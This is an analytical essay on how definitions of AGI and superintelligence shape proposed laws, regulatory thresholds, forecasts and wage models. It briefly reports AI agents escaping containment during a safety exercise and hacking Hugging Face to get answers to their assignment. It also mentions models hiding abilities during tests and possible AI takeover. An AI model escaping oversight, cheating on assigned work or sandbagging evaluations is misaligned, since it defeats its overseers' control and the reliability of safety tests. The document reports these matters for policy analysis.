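The definition of artificial superintelligence would help determine who is criminally liable under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

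Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

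The first definition is much easier to meet than the usual meaning of superintelligence, since a system that only matched people over a broad range would qualify. On Google DeepMind's levels, that system might be AGI but not superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, instead reported that the bill covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and did not mention those that only match it. A model as good as a competent adult at most office work would be legal under that description but could be illegal under the sponsors' summary.

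The summary also gives no human baseline. The best current models almost certainly match average adults across a broad range of tasks. The case that they match specialists at their own jobs is weaker, since the leading model in one test of long office assignments failed about three-quarters of its attempts. A prosecutor would therefore compare the models with average adults, while a defence lawyer would compare them with specialists. The wording about easy modification helps the prosecutor, because some changes that improve a model's performance are clearly easy to make, such as switching on the provider adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

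Current models could also fall under another part of the bill, which doesn't require them to be general. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes the full text, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six of them. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

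Schlangen's argument is simple:

1. The bill bans any system with a listed trait.
2. In announcing it, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".
3. So by the sponsors' own account, the bill bans AI that people already use.

The argument seems mostly right, though the word "automate" is open to dispute. Software that writes the code for an experiment automates part of AI research, but a person may still choose the experiment and interpret the result. A court could decide that the bill means the whole process. Even then, it would have to consider the words "greatly accelerate". METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A judge could reasonably decide that doubling the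 pace counts as greatly accelerating it. Hacking is harder to dispute, because current models can plainly do it.

The sponsors might accept the conclusion but deny that it's a problem. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar describes existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and calls for an immediate ban on such systems. Sanders says the companies' leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology. The announcement also refers to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate,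 and the sponsors present the bill as a way to hold them to that. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

The bill's vagueness would be a serious fault even to someone who thinks current models are already out of control and so has no reason to object to covering them. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and an engineer can't easily avoid recklessness without knowing how much acceleration is "great". It's also unclear what would happen to a banned model. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" in some cases and the "destruction" of superintelligence in others, a difference that would matter greatly to a hospital that relied on the model.

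Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement rather than superintelligence. According to Schlangen, the longer bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

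### Computing power and "general-purpose" models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general models without using the term AGI. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That wording is as vague as most definitions of AGI, so the European Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it, and if it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines exclude, for example, models trained only to play chess or predict the weather, however much computing power was used to train them.

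The Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. With 300 billion parameters and the same text, it would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and cross it. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the group.

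California has a similar law for developers of frontier models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is useful as a threshold mainly because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor measure of ability. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models lawmakers meant to regulate. It also doesn't count the computing power a model uses later, while it works on a problem.

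### Decisions about people

Other laws apply based on how a system is used, regardless of how capable it is. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can usually ask for a human to intervene.

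Software that rejects mortgage applications is covered, even if it is a crude formula from the 1990s that performs worse than a loan officer and can do nothing else. A highly capable model that only drafts the rejection letter isn't covered.

A lender could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every recommendation. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. On that reasoning, a lender whose staff accept 998 of every 1,000 recommendations unread would have trouble claiming that people make the decisions.

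California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

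These rules cover systems that would otherwise be easy to miss because they are very narrow and not obviously intelligent, even though their decisions matter to the people affected. The rules don't cover a model that breaks into a power station, because it isn't deciding on anyone's application.

### Action against particular models

In June 2026, the US government acted against specific models without using a general definition. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's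 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Hacking ability probably explains much of this. In April, Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in that ability. On 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department acted, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

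Hacking is a single domain, and a program that could break into any bank but do nothing else would worry a government as much as a general model with the same skill. Acting case by case also lets officials respond quickly to an ability that nobody thought to list in a law. However, companies can't tell in advance which models officials will act against, and courts have no stated standard for reviewing those decisions.

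### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text it hasn't seen. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its average error, or loss, is

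L = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N,

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the result of a fair coin toss.

OpenAI runs the test on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), so a small change in the score can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

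Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

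Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but has two objections. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, but each company would still be testing on different text.

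Mowshowitz's other, more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, and much of the recent progress came from later stages of development. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well,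 and Anthropic warns that this may be more dangerous. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track and to base limits on. It also tracks ability more closely than computing power does, because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. But companies already know how to make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

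### Microsoft's call for limits

In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposed that dangerous abilities should trigger government action. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. They would also limit autonomous AI research, with tighter restrictions as systems did more of the work without human direction. People could still use AI as a research assistant. Legislation would also authorize governments in advance to respond to other dangerous abilities, starting with demands for information and going as far as restricting access to computing power.

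The proposal is firmer in a heading, which calls for "legal limits on the development and use of the most dangerous AI capabilities", than in the executive summary, which calls for a "conversation about whether" to put such capabilities off-limits.

Microsoft and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban both single out AI that does AI research. The bill would outlaw a system that can greatly accelerate this research, even if people direct every step. Microsoft would instead consider how much the system does by itself. This approach would restrict fewer useful tools, but a company can quickly change a system's autonomy by altering its permissions. A government that tested a model as a supervised assistant would therefore learn little about what the same model might later do unsupervised.

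### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Can an outsider check it? | Who certifies it? | Does it catch domain systems? | How could someone game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion profit test | no; it involves a private forecast | OpenAI's board, under the original arrangement | yes, if profitable enough | change the forecast |
| AGI verified by a panel | no; the definition is unpublished | experts, after OpenAI declares AGI | unknown | time the declaration |
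| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | partly, by testing models | a new department, and courts | yes, if they have a listed trait | hide or weaken abilities during tests |
| EU threshold for training compute | roughly, by estimate | the developer reports; the Commission can overrule | no, if they can only do one task | use more computing power after training |
| GDPR and California rules on decisions | partly, through complaints and audits | regulators and courts | yes | add a reviewer who always agrees |
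| June 2026 export-control action | no; no published threshold | Commerce Department | in principle | lobby officials |
| Perplexity limit | no; each company uses private text | nobody yet | no | improve the model after pretraining |
| Microsoft's proposed testing | only if governments publish results | government testers | perhaps, if dangerous enough | test with fewer permissions |

The triggers that outsiders can check most easily tend to be the least informative about what a system can do. For example, outsiders can estimate training compute from the size of a model and its data, but a model just below the threshold may be more dangerous than one just above it. Tests of hacking ability measure something governments care about, but they require skilled testers, access to the model and some confidence that the results reflect the model's full ability. A sensible compromise is to use compute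 to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what to do about them. The EU's approach is close to this, since crossing the compute threshold leads to testing rather than a ban.

Certification is a problem for nearly all of these definitions. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and a developer stands to lose from reporting a dangerous ability. An expert panel or a government laboratory reduces the conflict of interest, but only if it can start an examination itself. The panel in the October 2025 agreement had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI. A public definition also helps, since outsiders can then object if the certifier misapplies it.

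Whether a trigger covers domain-specific systems depends on the risk it was written to address. A lender's credit scorer would fall under the GDPR and California rules and almost certainly none of the others, because it has no dangerous abilities and needs very little computing power but can decide whether a family gets a mortgage. A narrow hacking program would fall under the proposed superintelligence ban, though it is nothing like a superintelligence, and would probably not fall under the EU's duties for general-purpose models. A frontier model used at a bank could fall under several sets of rules at once, with the developer responsible for what the model can do and the bank for the loans.

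## How the choice of definition moves a forecast

A small change in how AGI is defined can move a forecast of its arrival by decades. The clearest evidence is the gap between the dates that different wordings produced in an autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Respondents gave three estimates per question, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They asked about human-level AI in two ways:

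- High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2047.
- Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast of 774 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

The instructions for both questions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

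The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is strange because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and picturing a robot surgeon may make full automation seem further off. People may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

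If the last explanation is right, part of the gap is a forecast about institutions that the respondents weren't asked to make. The size of that part can't be determined from the survey. The gap has appeared in more than one survey, though. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers in which the date for occupations was about 77 years after the date for tasks. In 2022 the difference was 104 years.

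Even with the same definition, the form of the question changed the forecast. People who named a year for each probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year reached 50% at 34 years. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* notes that if the questions about tasks and occupations are the same question, the combined median is 2073. A planner could therefore quote 2047, 2073 or 2116 from one survey.

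Other surveys use definitions that are easier to satisfy. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a 2019 questionnaire about machines that are "collectively" better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A large enough set of domain systems would qualify. These definitions are easy to confuse. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that definitions drive much of the disagreement about dates. Yet at one point they describe the 2023 question as being about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from a different survey and is much easier to satisfy than "every task better and more cheaply".

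### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

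- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Experts put the 75% point at 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is probably in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

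The question also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it exists. The institute had earlier asked a similar question, about what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. That share is not a probability, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will say "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

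The institute's 2026 post has a second definition in a footnote, which describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is considerably harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less. This poor record is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, but because it covers only 18 months, it is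 only weak evidence about 2050.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids vague definitions by listing tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date at which a single system could do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation
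- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about "general" AI is harder. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes its main requirements, which include a more adversarial Turing test, expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. (A scale model is enough.)

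In late October 2025, the median dates on Metaculus were October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. In the second half of 2026, they were September 2027 and November 2030, so the gap had shrunk from almost six years to about three. In November, the median for the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 15 April 2030. It had also been April 2030 in early 2025, before forecasters moved it more than three years later and then back. FutureSearch, which tracks well-known forecasters, found a similar swing. Most of them moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

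The weakly general date is still in the future, which is odd given what current models can do. The question requires one system to pass all four tests. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports the view of Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, that models have passed everything except the Atari game, but he credits a different model for each test: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge could ask for something that the model's developer forbids, and a refusal would reveal that the judge was talking to a machine.

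The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI partly reflects when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests and how they expect Metaculus to interpret them, neither of which matters to a bank. The harder Metaculus question shares this problem and can also miss changes that do matter to a bank. Software could replace every analyst there and still not qualify because it can't build a model car.

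### All, most or any

Much of a definition's effect on a forecast comes from how many abilities it requires. Suppose there are five relevant abilities, and each has an 80% chance of existing by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all five will exist by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

Abilities are unlikely to arrive independently, because the same research and computing power improve many of them together. Krakauer's finding that one common factor explained most of the variation in language models' scores also suggests that abilities are strongly correlated, though the correlation may be weakening. Suppose there is a 75% chance of fast progress and a 25% chance of slow progress, and each ability has a 95% chance of arriving if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it is slow. Each ability still has an 80% chance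 overall.

| The definition requires | Independent | Fast or slow progress | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 33% | 58% | 80% |
| at least four | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| at least three | 94% | 81% | 80% |
| at least one | over 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

The more correlated AI abilities are, the closer together the forecasts for different definitions of AGI will be. Whether AGI means "all" or "most" abilities makes little difference to the forecast of someone who expects one general model to acquire everything at about the same time, but it matters a great deal if they expect abilities to stay uneven.

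Usually, none of these rows gives the right forecast for a particular institution. If a bank only needs the ability to assess loans, the chance is 80% in every column. The 99.9% figure is the chance that at least one ability arrives, which might be one that no bank can use.

### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, or the automation of a large share of mental work. Todd likes the definition because it focuses on what matters most about AI and allows for systems that aren't very general, but he says it leaves unclear which systems would be transformative.

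That drawback is serious for anyone forecasting institutional change. Consider this argument:

1. Transformative AI will arrive by 2040.
2. Transformative AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.
3. So by 2040, society will have changed that much.

The second premise is true by definition, so the first already contains the whole conclusion. To support the first premise, a forecaster has to show that models will keep improving, that firms will adopt the technology, and that laws will let them. A graph of rising test scores supports a forecast of abilities, but it is only part of the evidence needed to forecast transformative AI.

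The argument is only partly circular if its conclusion is about a particular institution. An economy could grow ten times faster while judges still decided every bail case, so a forecaster would need a separate reason to expect courts to change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered a question about AI's effects, using a scale on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap is weak evidence because it compares an average with medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could be as important as agriculture without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. It's also possible that they didn't check whether their answers were consistent.

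### Milestones in a single domain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI progress that depends heavily on one domain, coding. According to a comment on the newsletter Interconnects that summarises the argument, AI first becomes a "superhuman coder" that can fully automate research engineering. People might then need only about five more years to automate the rest of AI research even without AI's help, and with that help the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

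An AI could reach the first milestone without knowing any law or medicine. Reaching it could still put an AI company's own programmers out of work, and in the scenario it leads to nearly everything else.

The Automated Coder is the successor to that milestone in the group's forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it arrives when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Todd describes the same milestone as AI that can replace the entire engineering staff, which is a stronger condition. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 70 with AI alone and 20 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder. But firing the engineers would cut its output by 30%, so it will probably keep them.

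The group has revised its dates several times, and the milestone in the headlines has changed too.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the single likeliest year; medians somewhat later |
| around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
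| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | all the forecasters: probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. These milestones are hard to tie to test results. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been predicting the Automated Coder from the length of the software tasks models could complete, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they concluded it was unclear what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

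For a while the AI 2027 scenario looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Then METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%.

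The new dates deserve some caution because Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though they rely on some of the same evidence.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks more than twenty years before the expert panel expects it to beat the 90th percentile at most office tasks. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap, because Lifland and colleagues are forecasting the harder achievement. The panel answered six months before METR's report, which may account for some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development.

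Other forecasters reacted to METR's report with dates for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "Time Until What?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both could be right, because an AI might seize power without being better than people at everything.

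### From ability to institutional change

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because an ability can exist long before it changes the labour market. For a single institution, it helps to divide that delay into separate steps.

The example here is an invented forecast that by 2032, most fund administration firms will let software release routine client reports without an employee's approval. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

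| Step | Chance | Running total | Does a definition of AGI cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can prepare and check a report as well as staff can | 90% | 90% | usually |
| It is cheap and reliable enough | 80% | 72% | sometimes the cost, rarely the reliability |
| Most firms adopt it | 60% | 43% | no |
| They let it release reports on its own | 40% | 17% | no |

The definitions differ most on the second step. Grace and colleagues require machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows them to cost five times as much, a price that could easily deter a small firm. Even the phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter doesn't cover the fourth step, permission.

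If we learned that AGI would arrive in time and be cheap and reliable, the first two steps would become certain, and the forecast would rise from 17% to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. If we learned instead that any firm adopting the software would let it release reports, the forecast would rise to 43%. In this example, asking the firms' insurers a question might be more useful than getting a better forecast of AGI.

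The best reply is that AGI would also change the later steps, adoption and permission. A firm might resist a program that only checks reports but find it hard to turn down one that can also install itself, train the staff and answer the regulator's questions. If AGI raised the chance of adoption to 90% and the chance of permission to 60%, the forecast would be 54%. Someone who thinks AGI is necessary for institutional change should explain how generality affects adoption and permission, since a domain system could also do the reports.

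Multiplying the steps along one route can also make almost any forecast look unlikely, because other routes may lead to the same result. For example, new firms built around the software might displace the old ones. If that had an independent 20% chance, the total would be 1 − 0.83 × 0.8, or about 34%. Institutions also sometimes skip the first step, as lenders do when they use untested credit scorers.

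The probabilities for the last two steps are probably the least reliable. The evidence in Nardo (2026), *Forecasting alpha is running out*, is Kokotajlo's earlier set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. His technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of his political and cultural forecasts did not. Nardo argues that taking trend lines seriously worked well for forecasting capabilities, but that in politics this method often can't be applied or gives the wrong answer.

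## Work and firms when some tasks stay human

Software that replaces every analyst at a bank is bad news for the analysts, but they can look for other work. Some economists have built an argument on this fact, and if it is right, AGI differs in kind from even a large number of domain systems:

1. Production needs many different tasks, and extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another.
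2. When machines take over some tasks, people move to the tasks that machines can't do.
3. Partial automation therefore raises the value of the remaining human work.
4. AGI can do every task, so people have nowhere left to move.
5. AGI would therefore reverse the effect on wages, while partial automation only changes its size.

### An example with ten tasks

An invented firm produces fund reports in ten tasks, from collecting share prices to phoning the client, with one worker on each. Let y₁ to y₁₀ be the amount of each task done in a day. Economists often combine such tasks with the formula

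Y = ((y₁^r + … + y₁₀^r) ÷ 10)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here Y is the firm's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Near 0, the tasks are like left and right shoes. At 0.5, r is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the ten amounts:

Y = 10 ÷ (1/y₁ + … + 1/y₁₀).

At the start, every y is 1 and so is output. Machines then take over nine tasks, leaving only the phone calls.

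| What happens | Sum of the ten fractions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do ten times as much of each of the nine tasks; nobody changes job | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 5.3 |
| The same, but all ten workers make phone calls | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 10 |
| The nine tasks become free and unlimited; nobody changes job | 0 + 1 = 1 | 10 |
| The same, but all ten workers make phone calls | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 100 |
| All ten tasks become free and unlimited | 0 | no limit |

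Wages also change sharply. At first, in a competitive market, each of the ten workers earns 0.1, a tenth of the output. Once machines do nine of the tasks for free, all the income goes to whoever makes the calls, and that worker's pay rises a hundredfold to 10. The other nine also earn 10 each if they learn to phone clients, and nothing if they can't. Once a machine can make the calls for free too, everyone's pay falls to nothing, but the reports are also free.

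These numbers are larger than they would be in practice because they assume that free tasks use no electricity, workers retrain overnight, and the firm finds clients for 100 times as many reports. A real firm would run out of clients and dismiss people, so the argument holds only for a whole economy, where dismissed workers can find other jobs. The result also depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.3, nine free tasks raise output only 2.7-fold when nobody moves and 27-fold when everybody does. If σ is 1 or more, a single free task makes output unlimited, and the first premise fails.

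### Wages can fall before AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do everything below a line that rises over time. If Φ is the share of tasks below the line and A is the general level of productivity, wages can't exceed

A × (1 − Φ)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

With σ at 0.5, the wage ceiling is 100A when machines can do 90% of tasks, as in the example, and 10,000A when they can do 99%. When they can do all tasks, the ceiling drops to A, the wage in an economy with no machines.

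Wages reach the ceiling only if machines are unlimited, and real economies have to build them first. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas for a hypothetical economy with ten machines per worker, where each machine does as much work as one person and A is 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker, ten machines each | Wage, ten machines each | Wage ceiling, unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
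| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. At 90%, people are crowded into so few tasks that their work is hardly scarcer than machine work and pays little more. The third premise is therefore true only up to a point. Whether the fifth is true depends on how many machines there are. If they are unlimited, the last few tasks make an enormous difference to wages. With ten machines per worker, nearly all the fall in wages happens before AGI, and a wave of domain systems could cause it.

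Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, in which people save and build more machines over time:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. Output eventually grows 18% a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
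- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

The model's starting values imply that the collapse would cut wages by about 64% from their initial level. The single household in the simulated economy gets richer anyway because it owns all the machines, but a real worker with no savings or shares would not.

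### What people earn after AGI

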